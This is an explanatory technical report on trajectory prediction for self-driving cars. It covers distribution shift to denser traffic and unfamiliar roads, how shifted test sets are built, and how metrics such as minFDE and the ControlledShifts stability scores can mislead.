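# How driving trajectory predictors generalise to denser traffic and unfamiliar scenes

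## What a trajectory predictor does and how test data can differ from training data

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, estimates where the road users around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. In most such cars, a perception module first turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of tracked vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which researchers call agents. The predictor extends those tracks into the future, and a planner then chooses a path that keeps clear of them. Early predictors extended each track with a simple model of motion, or picked a manoeuvre from a fixed list. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, notes that these motion models are reliable only over short horizons and that manoeuvre lists are hard to tune for dense city traffic. Neural networks that learn from hundreds of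 thousands of recorded scenes have largely replaced both.

A trajectory predictor tends to be accurate on scenes that resemble the recordings it was trained on. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists unfamiliar road geometry and changing traffic density among the conditions that a deployed car will meet but a finite dataset will cover badly. Accuracy often falls sharply in these conditions. Measuring the fall requires knowing a predictor's inputs and outputs, and how one set of scenes can differ from another.

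### The task

A recorded scenario holds the tracks of $N$ agents, usually sampled ten times a second, and a map of lanes and crossings. The creators of the dataset fix a moment that cuts every track into a history and a future, and they name one or more target agents whose futures the model must predict. In notation close to that of Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, the input is

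$$x = (h_1, \dots, h_N, C)$$

where $h_i$ is the history of agent $i$ and $C$ is the map. For a target agent the model returns $K$ possible paths $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The recording contains only one true future, $y$.

The model predicts several paths because more than one future is often plausible given the same past. For example, a car slowing before a junction may turn or go straight on. Benchmarks usually set the number of paths, $K$, to 6. They also report results for $K = 1$, which test only the most probable path.

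Most benchmarks test marginal prediction, in which each target agent gets its own $K$ paths and its own probabilities. When two cars approach a merge, the model may assign a high probability to each car going first, even though the two paths would collide. In joint prediction, each of the $K$ futures covers the whole scene, with one path for every agent and a single probability for the whole future. *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) switches between the two tasks by changing its training loss. For joint prediction, it adds up the errors of all agents within each future and trains only the future with the smallest total. For marginal prediction, it picks the best future for each agent separately. Marginal prediction remains more popular, according to Yao, because it takes less computation and is easier to score.

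### One scene through a transformer

Nearly all the predictors discussed here are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) designed Wayformer to be as simple as possible, which makes it a convenient example.

Suppose the target agent is a car waiting to turn left at a busy junction. The software first shifts and rotates the scene so that this car sits at the origin, facing a standard direction. It then gathers the car's own history, the histories of a fixed number of the closest other agents, the closest pieces of road (short line segments labelled by type), and the state of the nearest traffic lights. A small learned layer turns each item into a vector of standard length, called a token. Wayformer uses one token per object per time step, while other models use a single token for an agent's whole history.

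The encoder lets the tokens exchange information. From each token the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of them vectors. Token $i$ then gives token $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the new content of token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. If training has gone well, the tokens of the turning car put much of their weight on the oncoming van and little on a parked one. The weights always add up to one, so each extra token takes some share from the rest, however small.

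The decoder starts from $K$ further learned query vectors, which are the same for every scene. Each query attends to the encoded scene and produces one candidate path, with a mean position and a spread for every future step, and a score that becomes the path's probability. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the true future and moves its path closer to that future. It doesn't correct the other candidates' paths, so they can cover other possibilities.

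SceneTransformer, by Ngiam and colleagues, keeps a table of agents by time steps and alternates between attention along each agent's own history and attention across agents at a single time step. It uses one origin for the whole scene, so it can predict every agent in a single pass, whereas an agent-centred model such as Wayformer has to re-centre the scene on each target.

### Where the number of agents enters

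The attention formula works with any number of tokens, so the same trained weights can process a scene with five agents or five hundred, though they may not do it well. Other factors set the practical limits.

Denser traffic increases the computation that attention requires. Every token attends to every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. SceneTransformer reduces this computation by splitting attention into a part across time and a part across agents, but the part across agents still grows with the square of the number of agents.

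During training, a graphics processor handles a batch of scenes at once, packed into one array with fixed dimensions, but scenes rarely have the same number of agents. The usual solution is to fill the sparser scenes with empty entries, called padding, and hide these from the network with a mask. The mask sets the unwanted attention scores to minus infinity before the attention weights are computed, which makes those weights exactly zero. With correct masking, padding doesn't affect the prediction, but it still wastes computation. *A Diffusion-Model of Joint Interactive Navigation* (2023) handles padded agents with attention masks. *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022), on pedestrian forecasting, uses masks to block attention between people further apart than a set distance. *AgentFormer* (2021) removes missing entries from the sequence instead of filling the gaps left when agents drop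 out of view.

Crowded scenes have the opposite problem, and Yao observes that complex scenes often have to lose some agents and map elements to fit the fixed size. Wayformer, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the nearest agents. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) tried to train a model called QCNet on Waymo's recordings but ran out of memory on a cluster with 192 GB. They then used only the 50 agents and 80 map elements closest to the self-driving car, and later named this limit as a possible reason for QCNet's disappointing results on a second dataset.

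A cap of 50 agents can remove most of a scene. In the Waymo scenarios that Navarro and colleagues analysed, human annotators judged between 0 and roughly 500 agents per scene irrelevant to the self-driving car's behaviour, and the remaining agents numbered up to about 50. Capped models usually keep the nearest agents, but distance is only a rough guide to relevance. A lorry blocking the exit of a junction, for example, may be further away than a row of parked cars. Caps also make density experiments harder to interpret. With a limit of 50, a scene of 100 agents and a scene of 300 both reach the network as 50 agents, packed into a smaller area in the second case. A claim that a model copes with 300 agents is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many of them it received.

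### Scoring a prediction

The standard error measures compare the $K$ predicted paths with the one true path. With $T$ future time steps, the two basic ones are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,t} - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}_{k,T} - y_T \rVert$$

Minimum average displacement error is the mean distance in metres between the true path and the best predicted one. Minimum final displacement error is the distance at the final time step only.

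In an invented example, a car drives straight ahead through the points (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), in metres, and the model predicts three possible paths.

| Path | Probability | Predicted points | Errors (m) | Mean error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speeds up | 0.5 | (10, 0), (21, 0), (35, 0) | 0, 1, 5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B: drifts left | 0.3 | (10, 0.5), (20, 1), (30, 3) | 0.5, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
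| C: brakes, then recovers | 0.2 | (8, 0), (17, 0), (29, 0) | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Path B has the smallest mean error, so minADE is 1.5 m. Path C ends closest to the true endpoint, so minFDE is 1.0 m. Under Yao's formulas above, the two measures can come from different paths. Wang and colleagues instead choose the path with the best endpoint and average the error along it, which here gives path C and a minADE of 2.0 m. Two studies' minADE values are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

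The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true path. In Argoverse, a family of datasets introduced below, the limit is 2 m from the true endpoint. Path C ends within 1 m, so the example is a hit. With $K = 1$, only path A would count, and its 5 m error would be a miss. Waymo's limits grow with the agent's speed and are different for errors along the road and errors across it.

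None of these measures reflects the probability the model gave path C, which was the lowest of the three. Brier-FDE does, by adding a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best path. Here, Brier-FDE is $1.0 + (1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.64$. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it matters most when the distances are small. Wang and colleagues point to a related weakness of all best-of-$K$ scores. A model can score well by spreading its predictions widely enough that one falls close to the true path, even if together they leave the planner with no road that looks free.

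Papers define collision rate in different ways. Navarro and colleagues count the scenarios in which a predicted path comes within a set distance (0.25 m in their experiments) of another agent's recorded path. Wang and colleagues describe a version that counts how often the agents' most confident predicted paths collide with each other, which tests whether the predictions are consistent. Both measures depend on how many agents are present, so even a very inaccurate prediction produces no collisions on an empty road.

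Joint prediction is measured with JADE and JFDE, which Yao lists as minSADE and minSFDE. They average the errors over all scored agents in each future and then choose the future with the lowest average, so every agent is scored on the same future. If a second car is added to the example, A, B and C become futures of the whole scene, and the second car has mean errors of 1.0, 3.5 and 2.0 m and final errors of 1.5, 6.0 and 4.0 m. Scored separately, the first car has its lowest mean error in B and the second in A, for an average minADE of 1.25 m. Scored jointly, the two cars' mean errors average 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0 m in the three futures, so JADE is 1.5 m. Their final errors average 3.25, 4.5 and 2.5 m, so JFDE is 2.5 m, twice the average minFDE of 1.25 m. JADE can never be lower than minADE on the same predictions, provided both use Yao's convention. The difference tends to widen as more agents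 are scored, because it is harder to find a single future that is accurate for all of them.

### The datasets and models

Four public datasets supply most of the evidence on how predictors generalise.

| Dataset | Recorded scenes | History and future | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | about 324,000 | 2 s and 3 s | Miami, Pittsburgh |
| Argoverse 2 | about 250,000 | 5 s and 6 s | six cities |
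| Waymo Open Motion | about 576,000 | 1.1 s and 8 s | six cities |
| nuScenes | 1,000 | 2 s and 6 s | Boston, Singapore |

The sizes and time spans in the first three rows come from Yao, and the Argoverse 1 cities come from *Foresight in Motion* (2025). *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) gives the size and cities of nuScenes, and *BEVTraj* (2025) gives its time spans. The counts are not directly comparable, because a nuScenes scene is a longer stretch of driving that yields many prediction cases. Nayakanti and colleagues describe Waymo's data as 1.1 million examples cut from 103,000 recordings of 20 seconds. The standard nuScenes annotations come twice a second, compared with ten times a second for the other three datasets, so researchers often interpolate them.

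Seven models recur in this report. Navarro and colleagues compared four of them, AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and Motion Transformer, or MTR (27.2 million). They had cut MTR down from 60 million parameters to save computation. AutoBot and SceneTransformer alternate between attention over time and attention over agents. MTR starts from a set of candidate destinations and refines a path towards each. HiVT (Hierarchical Vector Transformer) first summarises each agent's neighbourhood and then passes information between neighbourhoods. QCNet describes each agent and each piece of road in its own coordinate frame, so that no single agent is the centre of the scene. HPNet adds attention to its own forecasts from a few moments earlier.

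### Kinds of distribution shift

Training scenes and test scenes are both samples of pairs $(x, y)$, an input and the future that followed it. The probability of a pair splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes which scenes occur, and the second describes what people do next in a given scene. Distribution shift means that the product of the two differs between training and test data, and a change in either factor can cause this.

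In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when $x$ is believed to cause $y$, which is plausible for drivers reacting to traffic. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), which is about traffic signal control, gives changed traffic volume as its example and treats the problem as a lack of data that more data, where available, can fix. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is called concept shift.

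In dense traffic, a predictor may face a change in its inputs, $p(x)$, or in how drivers behave given those inputs, $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a model trained on quiet mid-morning recordings might be tested in the same city at rush hour, with 80 agents instead of 15. If drivers still brake and merge as before when given the same gap and speed, only $p(x)$ has changed. In another city, a junction might be exactly as crowded as one in the training data, but drivers might squeeze into gaps that the recorded drivers would have refused. This is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, and no amount of extra rush-hour data from the first city would correct the resulting errors.

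In practice the two kinds of shift often occur together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the general point that a change in how or where a system operates can alter both inputs and labels. A less obvious cause is a cap on the number of agents the network receives. If the software keeps only the nearest 50, the agents it drops in heavy traffic may be the reason a driver brakes. The relation between the shortened input and the future then changes, even though drivers behave as before. Error can also rise because some crowded scenes have less predictable futures than quiet ones, and even a model with the exact $p(y \mid x)$ would do worse on them.

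Changes in $p(x)$ vary in severity. In a subpopulation shift, a kind of scene that was rare in training is common in the test set. For example, scenes with more than 60 agents might make up 2% of the training set and half of the test set. The model has seen such scenes but may predict them poorly, because they hardly affected its average error in training. Extrapolation is harder. If training contained no scene with more than 60 agents, as happens when an experimenter re-splits a dataset by density, the model's behaviour above that number depends on how its architecture handles inputs outside the training range. Whether a scene counts as extrapolation depends on the property being considered. A junction with 90 agents may be outside the training range in its number of agents but have an ordinary road layout.

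A score on a benchmark's official test set is an in-distribution score, because the test scenes are new draws from the same distribution as the training data. The benchmark's creators withhold the answers from competitors, which guards against memorising, but Yao and colleagues point out that the withheld scenes share the training data's sensors, map format, processing, geography and rules for selecting scenes.

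Navarro and colleagues show how little a test on randomly split data reveals. They divided about 45,000 Waymo scenarios at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained five models, one of them a simple reference that sees only the self-driving car's own track. On average, minFDE was 0.57% higher on the test part than on the validation part. Wayformer's minFDE rose from 2.306 to 2.327 m, and its miss rate rose more, from 0.385 to 0.404, a relative increase of 5% even though the data had not shifted. Each model was trained only once, so a gap of that size in one measure for one model is weak evidence.

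## Building a test set with a known shift

Testing how well a predictor generalises to denser traffic or unfamiliar roads requires test scenes that differ from the training scenes in a specified way. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) sorts robustness tests into slicing, perturbation and dataset shift. Dataset shift can mean either re-splitting one dataset or testing on another, so there are four options in all.

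### Four ways to obtain shifted scenes

Slicing takes the least work. The experimenter groups the scenes in a trained model's ordinary test set by some property, such as the number of agents, and compares the model's error across groups. The model, its training data and the recording equipment are the same for every group. However, the model has usually trained on scenes from all of the groups. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo data, reports more than 32 agents in 46% of scenes and more than 64 in 11%. A model trained on this data has seen many scenes with more than 64 agents, so its error on that slice is weak evidence of how it would perform if it had not trained on such scenes.

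Perturbation means editing each test scene while keeping the true future. Roelofs and colleagues deleted the background agents, which human annotators had judged irrelevant to the self-driving car's behaviour. If the driver would have behaved identically without them, the same true path applies to both versions of the scene, and any change in the prediction comes from the model. Comparing each scene with itself also controls for the road and the difficulty of the motion. The method depends on the annotators' labels, however. Five annotators watched each recording, and the team kept every agent that any of them had marked as relevant, but 24% of these agents were marked by only one annotator. An edited scene may also look like nothing in real traffic, such as a city street without a single parked car. Deletion only makes scenes emptier, so it cannot directly show how predictors handle denser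 traffic.

To re-split a dataset, the experimenter pools its scenes, withholds those with a chosen property and trains a new model on the rest. The sensors, map format and tracking software stay the same. Each new split requires at least one training run, and no re-split can produce conditions that the dataset lacks, such as German roads in American recordings. *Shifts* (2021) divides its vehicle motion data with this kind of test in mind. The in-domain parts match the training data in location and precipitation, and the shifted parts differ in at least one of the two.

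Testing on another dataset comes closest to deployment, but the result is the hardest to interpret. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 scenarios each from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan, a planning research dataset. Averaged over the middle half of scenarios, Waymo scenes had about 49 vehicles and 3 pedestrians, while nuPlan scenes had about 33 vehicles and 21 pedestrians. The team converted everything to ten samples a second and merged the agent types, but the scenarios still lasted 9.1 seconds in Waymo and 6 seconds in nuPlan. If a model trained on Waymo did badly on nuPlan, the pedestrians, the map format and the tracking could all have contributed.

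### Re-splitting in two steps

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro and colleagues describe any re-split of a set of scenarios $\mathcal{S}$ with two functions:

$$c: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{E}, \qquad f: \mathcal{E} \to \{\text{seen}, \text{unseen}\}$$

The characterisation function $c$ turns a scenario into a number or a vector that describes the property of interest. The splitting function $f$ then assigns the scenario to the seen or the unseen part, based on how its value compares with those of the other scenarios. Usually $f$ puts the tail, meaning the most extreme values, in the unseen part. Models train and validate on the seen part only. An experimenter can study a different property by replacing only $c$.

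The team built three benchmarks this way. For BackgroundAgents, $c$ is the number of background agents, and $f$ holds out the 15% of scenarios with the most agents. EgoSafeShift is built the same way, using a score for how dangerous the situation is for the self-driving car. Environments holds out clusters of scenarios whose road networks differ most clearly from the rest.

The BackgroundAgents test set consists of the withheld scenarios with their background agents masked out, while the training scenarios keep theirs. The error on this test set therefore mixes the effect of unfamiliar scenes with the effect of deleting agents. An appendix to the paper describes the test scenes as densely populated with background agents, which is true only before the masking.

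All three benchmarks use the same roughly 45,000 Waymo scenarios, 70/15/15 proportions and five models as the random split described earlier, which serves as the uniform control. The simple reference model, called the naive model, has 624,000 parameters. Training each of the five models on each of the four splits takes 20 runs. The paper summarises the results in a quality score, relative to the naive model, and a stability score, relative to the same model under the uniform split.

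Navarro and colleagues trained every model once per benchmark. A second run with a different random start could give a different gap, so training once doesn't show, as they argue, that all reported differences are due to the shift. The uniform control does show how much the error varies from one random sample of scenes to another. Brier-FDE and minADE rose by about 0.4% on average from validation to test, much like minFDE, and the miss rate rose by 1.25%. The collision rate hardly changed on average, but AutoBot's fell by 7.3% and SceneTransformer's rose by 4.0%. A 5% change in one model's collision rate on a shifted benchmark could therefore be chance, but a 20% rise in minFDE would be hard to explain that way.

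### A split of 20 scenarios

Suppose a dataset has only 20 scenarios, $c$ counts the agents in each, and $f$ holds out the three with the highest counts. The table lists the agent counts in each part of this split and of one possible uniform split.

| Split | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agent count | 4, 6, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 24, 27, 31, 42, 55 | 7, 22, 36 | 68, 90, 130 |
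| Uniform control | 4, 7, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 22, 27, 31, 36, 55, 90, 130 | 6, 19, 42 | 9, 24, 68 |

In the uniform split, the training and test scenes both average about 34 agents. In the split by agent count, the test scenes average 96 agents and the training scenes only 20, because holding out the most crowded scenes for testing also leaves the training set less crowded than in the uniform split.

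Slicing would mean taking the model from the uniform split and measuring its error on the test scene with 68 agents. That model trained on scenes with 90 and 130 agents, so the slice measures how well a model handles dense traffic when its training data included some. A company needs to know this before adding more cars in a city it has already recorded. The model from the split by agent count trained on scenes with at most 55 agents, so its test error measures how well it extrapolates to denser traffic.

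Both methods compare dense scenes with sparse ones, so their results include any difficulty inherent to dense scenes. To isolate the effect of missing training data, the experimenter has to test two models on the same dense scenes, one trained with other dense scenes and one trained with sparse scenes in their place. As an invented example, suppose both models have a minFDE of 2.0 m on sparse test scenes. On dense test scenes, the model trained with dense traffic has an error of 2.6 m and the model trained without it has an error of 3.1 m. Slicing alone would give a rise of 0.6 m, and re-splitting alone a rise of 1.1 m. The absence of dense training scenes accounts for the 0.5 m difference. *ControlledShifts* reports gaps like the 1.1 m rise, because it doesn't give the control models' errors on the withheld tail.

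### Keeping the training data out of the test

Waymo's scenarios are overlapping 9.1-second windows that Ettinger and colleagues cut from 20-second recordings. The windows start at 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds in the training set, and at 0, 5 and 10 seconds in the validation and test sets. A window that starts at 4 seconds contains seven of the eight seconds that a model must predict in the window that starts at 5. The official split prevents this overlap from leaking test data into training. Before cutting any windows, the team assigned each recording to training, validation or test by a hash of its date and vehicle, which keeps everything one car recorded in a day in the same set. An experimenter who pools the windows and re-splits them loses that protection.

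This could affect *ControlledShifts*. Its scenarios presumably come from Waymo's validation recordings, because the background-agent labels cover only those. Neighbouring windows in that set share 4.1 seconds. Suppose each recording supplies three windows, and a random split gives each window a 70% chance of going to training. A middle window in the test set then has a $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$ chance of overlapping a training window, and an outer one has a 70% chance, for an average of 77%. Navarro and colleagues do not describe how they handled such overlaps.

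A leak of this kind would exaggerate the gap between seen and unseen scenes. Windows from one recording have similar agent counts and nearly the same roads, so $f$ would usually withhold them together, and few test scenes would have a neighbour in training. Validation scenes are drawn at random from the seen part, so they would often have a neighbour in training, and their error would be too low. The problem wouldn't show up in the uniform control, because the leak lowers its validation and test errors equally.

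The remedy is to assign each whole recording to either the training set or the test set. The problem is smaller in Argoverse 2 because *Argoverse 2* (2023) describes its 250,000 scenarios as non-overlapping, but windows that don't overlap can still show the same place moments apart. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which is about generating driving video, treats testing on such windows as separate from, and easier than, testing on unseen scenes. In its seen-scenario split, a model might be trained on frames 0 to 40 of a scene and tested on frames 42 to 82. Its unseen-scenario split excludes all clips of the test scenes from training.

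Most experiments put each scenario entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) instead assigns individual target agents, because two agents in one scene can face very different situations, such as one car waiting at a red light while another swerves around a cyclist. This makes $c$ more precise, but the test agent's surroundings may already have appeared in training, and its own track may have been an input when the model learned to predict its neighbour. Splitting by agent is therefore a poor choice for studying density or road layout, which all agents in a scene largely share.

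### Choosing scenes without looking at their outcome

If $c$ uses the recorded future, it selects scenes partly by how they turned out. In the notation used earlier, with input $x$, future $y$ and a threshold $\tau$ for the tail, a $c$ that depends only on the input gives

$$p(y \mid x,\; c(x) > \tau) = p(y \mid x)$$

Whether $c(x) > \tau$ depends only on $x$, so withholding the tail changes which scenes occur but not the distribution of $y$ given $x$. This is a covariate shift. If $c$ also depends on $y$, that conditional distribution generally differs between the training and test sets. For example, two cars might approach a junction in exactly the same way, with one braking early and the other narrowly missing a cyclist. A danger score computed from the full recordings would put the near miss in the test set and the calm outcome in the training set, so even a perfect model of the training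 data would be wrong about the test set.

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) re-split Waymo data by scoring about 170,000 scenarios for danger and withholding the top 20%. Each agent's score is the higher of two values, one from the recorded tracks and one that assumes the agent kept to its lane at constant speed. The collision rate of the recorded tracks was 0.005 in the validation part and 0.017 in the withheld part, compared with 0.008 and 0.009 in the corresponding parts of a uniform split. Some of the predictors' extra collisions on the withheld scenes could therefore come from what the drivers actually did.

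Stoler and colleagues also tried variants of the score. When they used only the recorded tracks, MTR's minFDE was higher on the withheld scenes than on the validation scenes (1.64 m against 1.57 m). When they used only extrapolated tracks, which require no knowledge of the future, it was lower on the withheld scenes (1.55 m against 1.61 m). The differences are small, but they suggest that using the recorded future to score scenes made the test harder.

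Even a simple agent count can depend on the future. A pedestrian who appears three seconds after the moment of prediction is in the recording but not in the model's input, so the count should include only agents visible in the history. The count of background agents has a similar flaw, because the annotators watched the full 20 seconds. Stoler and colleagues avoid this in *LongComp* by describing each agent's situation from its history alone.

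### Checking what else differs

Scenes with many agents may also have more turning, more pedestrians or higher speeds, so a split by density can be mainly a split by difficulty. The usual check is Kalman difficulty, the prediction error of a linear Kalman filter. The filter estimates an agent's position and velocity from its history and extends them with a simple motion model, ignoring the road and other agents. *LongComp* averages the distance between the predicted and true positions at 2, 4 and 6 seconds ahead. The *ScenarioCharacterization* toolkit by Navarro and colleagues calculates a version of this measure for each agent in a dataset.

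If the unseen part is harder on average, the experimenter can sort both parts into bands of similar difficulty and compare errors within each band. In *LongComp*, Stoler and colleagues chose which situations to withhold by difficulty, so the test sets were about 20% harder than the validation sets. They averaged errors over difficulty classes so that the many easy cases would not dominate. Dense traffic can cause the opposite problem, because cars in a jam barely move. This keeps errors in metres small and could hide a real loss of accuracy.

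The naive model in *ControlledShifts* provides a second check. It doesn't receive other agents as input, so they cannot affect its predictions. Its minFDE still rose by 12% on BackgroundAgents and fell by 5% on Environments, so the self-driving car's own motion was apparently harder to predict in the first unseen set and easier in the second.

Experimenters who build several benchmarks should also check that the test sets measure different things. Navarro and colleagues measured the overlap between two test sets as the number of scenarios they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 1% for BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift and 8 or 9% for every other pair, including those with the uniform control. They take these low values as evidence that the benchmarks test distinct conditions, but two random test sets, each holding 15% of the data, would overlap by $0.15^2 /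 (0.30 - 0.15^2)$, or about 8%. Most pairs are therefore only about as distinct as random selections would be.

Only the 1% figure differs from what we would expect by chance, and it shows that the scenes with the most background agents are rarely among the most dangerous. This may be partly because the original SafeShift score divides a scene's total by its number of agents, so a row of parked cars would lower the score.

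An overlap of 8% with the uniform test set is roughly 1,000 scenarios per benchmark. Neither the uniform models nor the benchmark's own models were trained on these scenarios, so for EgoSafeShift and Environments, both models could be tested on the same withheld scenes, a comparison that *ControlledShifts* lacks. For BackgroundAgents, the scenes would first need the same masking, or none, for both models.

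## Scoring the loss of accuracy

A re-split dataset gives two errors for each model, one on seen validation scenes and one on unseen test scenes. Researchers combine the two in several ways, and the choice of formula can change whether a model looks robust or fragile.

### Absolute errors and gaps

The plainest score is the absolute error on unseen scenes, in metres. This is the error a planner would have to cope with, but it doesn't show how much of it the shift caused. A generalisation gap compares the unseen error with a seen one. Write $e_S(m)$ and $e_U(m)$ for the errors of model $m$ on the seen and unseen sets, and $b$ for a fixed baseline model. Researchers use two versions of the gap:

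$$g_{\text{own}}(m) = \frac{e_U(m) - e_S(m)}{e_S(m)}, \qquad g_{\text{base}}(m) = \frac{e_U(m) - e_S(b)}{e_S(b)}$$

The two can move in opposite directions, as these invented minFDE values show.

| Model | Seen (m) | Unseen (m) | Gap against own seen error | Gap against baseline's seen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Model A | 1.6 | 2.2 | 37.5% | 10% |
| Model B | 2.3 | 2.5 | 8.7% | 25% |

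Model A is more accurate than the baseline on both sets, but it improved more on the seen scenes. As a result, the gap against its own seen error nearly doubles, while the gap against the baseline halves. Model B is less accurate than the baseline on both sets but has the smallest gap against its own seen error. Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor may degrade little because it had little accuracy to lose.

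The gap against a model's own seen error shows developers how far a validation score will understate the error after the shift, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models. The gap against a fixed baseline has the same denominator for every model, so it ranks models exactly as the absolute unseen error does. A method that improves predictions equally on seen and unseen scenes will therefore appear to have narrowed the gap. Stoler and colleagues report the *LongComp* results against a fixed baseline, an unmodified MTR. Readers can calculate either gap if a paper gives the raw errors on both seen and unseen scenes. For edited scenes, another possible measure is the absolute change in each scene's error.

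The size of a gap also depends on the error measure. On the harder of the two *LongComp* test sets, MTR's minADE rose by 7.8%, its minFDE by 19.0% and its Brier-FDE by 17.4%. Stoler and colleagues average the three to get a headline gap of 14.7%. Brier-FDE includes minFDE, so this average counts the endpoint error twice.

### What a mean over scenes conceals

Most papers average the error over all test scenes, which gives rare scenes very little influence. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Den-TP*, a study of how to choose training scenes by agent count, that scenes with more than 60 agents make up less than 2.5% of Argoverse 1. The smaller of the two HiVT models they tested has an overall minADE of 0.695 m.

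For illustration, suppose that exactly 2.5% of scenes are dense, with a minADE of 1.30 m, and that the rest average 0.68 m. These two values are invented, but they give a realistic mean:

$$0.025 \times 1.30 + 0.975 \times 0.68 = 0.6955 \text{ m}$$

A new training method now cuts the error on dense scenes by 20%, to 1.04 m. The mean error falls by $0.025 \times 0.26 = 0.0065$ m, or less than 1%. If the method also raised the error on the other scenes by 1%, the mean would not improve. A developer who looked only at the mean would probably discard the method despite its large improvement in heavy traffic.

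A mean can also hide differences between scenes in what a model relies on. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AgentFormer on nuScenes with and without its map. Removing the map raised the final error by 0.32 m overall, but by 0.27 m in scenes with four to eight agents and by 0.46 m in scenes with nine or more.

The remedy is to report the error for each group of scenes. If a single number is necessary, the experimenter can average the groups with equal weight. In the invented example, the equal-weight mean falls from 0.99 m to 0.86 m, a drop of 13%. Equal weighting makes the score noisier, because half of it depends on 2.5% of the scenes.

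### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues designed two scores for *ControlledShifts* that combine five error measures: Brier-FDE, minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate. For each measure $m$ and each part of the split, they divide the error of a reference model $r$ by the error of the predictor $p$:

$$\rho_{\text{split}}^{(m,p,r)} = \frac{m_{\text{split}}^{(r)}}{m_{\text{split}}^{(p)}}$$

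A ratio above 1 means that the predictor has the lower error. The score on one benchmark is the geometric mean of the seen and unseen ratios, averaged over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of measures:

$$R^{(p,r)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}^{(m,p,r)} \cdot \rho_{\text{unseen}}^{(m,p,r)}}$$

The quality score compares a predictor with the naive model on the same benchmark. The stability score compares it with the same architecture trained and tested on the uniform split. Each model's overall quality and stability scores are averages over the three shifted benchmarks.

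Wayformer's published stability on BackgroundAgents is 0.917. The table recomputes it from the published errors, with the uniform value first in each pair.

| Measure | Seen errors | Seen ratio | Unseen errors | Unseen ratio | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-FDE | 2.792 / 2.901 | 0.962 | 2.806 / 3.486 | 0.805 | 0.880 |
| minFDE | 2.306 / 2.426 | 0.951 | 2.327 / 2.944 | 0.790 | 0.867 |
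| minADE | 0.880 / 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.887 / 1.131 | 0.784 | 0.865 |
| Miss rate | 0.385 / 0.414 | 0.930 | 0.404 / 0.535 | 0.755 | 0.838 |
| Collision rate | 0.060 / 0.067 | 0.896 | 0.061 / 0.042 | 1.452 | 1.140 |

The four accuracy measures average 0.863. The collision rate scores 1.140 and raises the average to 0.918, which matches the published score apart from rounding. The collision rate also raises MTR's score to a near-perfect 0.991, because it scores 1.231 while the four accuracy measures average 0.932.

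A model's collision rate can fall without the model becoming more robust. Masking the background agents in the BackgroundAgents test scenes leaves fewer agents for a predicted path to hit. The naive model's collision rate fell by 12% from seen to unseen scenes even though its minFDE rose, and it cannot have become better at avoiding agents that it never receives as input. On this benchmark, it is better to report the collision rate separately than to include it in the average.

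Leaving out the collision rate changes the ranking. AutoBot has the lowest published stability on BackgroundAgents, 0.824, compared with 0.915 for SceneTransformer and 0.917 for Wayformer. On the four accuracy measures alone, all three score about 0.86. AutoBot's low stability therefore comes from its collision rate, which rose from 0.016 on the uniform test set to 0.026. That is still the lowest unseen collision rate of the five models.

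Readers can also mistake good stability for a small gap between seen and unseen error. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's minFDE rose by 11% from seen to unseen scenes, yet its stability is 1.033. The model trained for that benchmark had a lower seen error than its uniform counterpart (2.113 m against 2.306 m), and this advantage offsets the loss on unseen scenes in the geometric mean.

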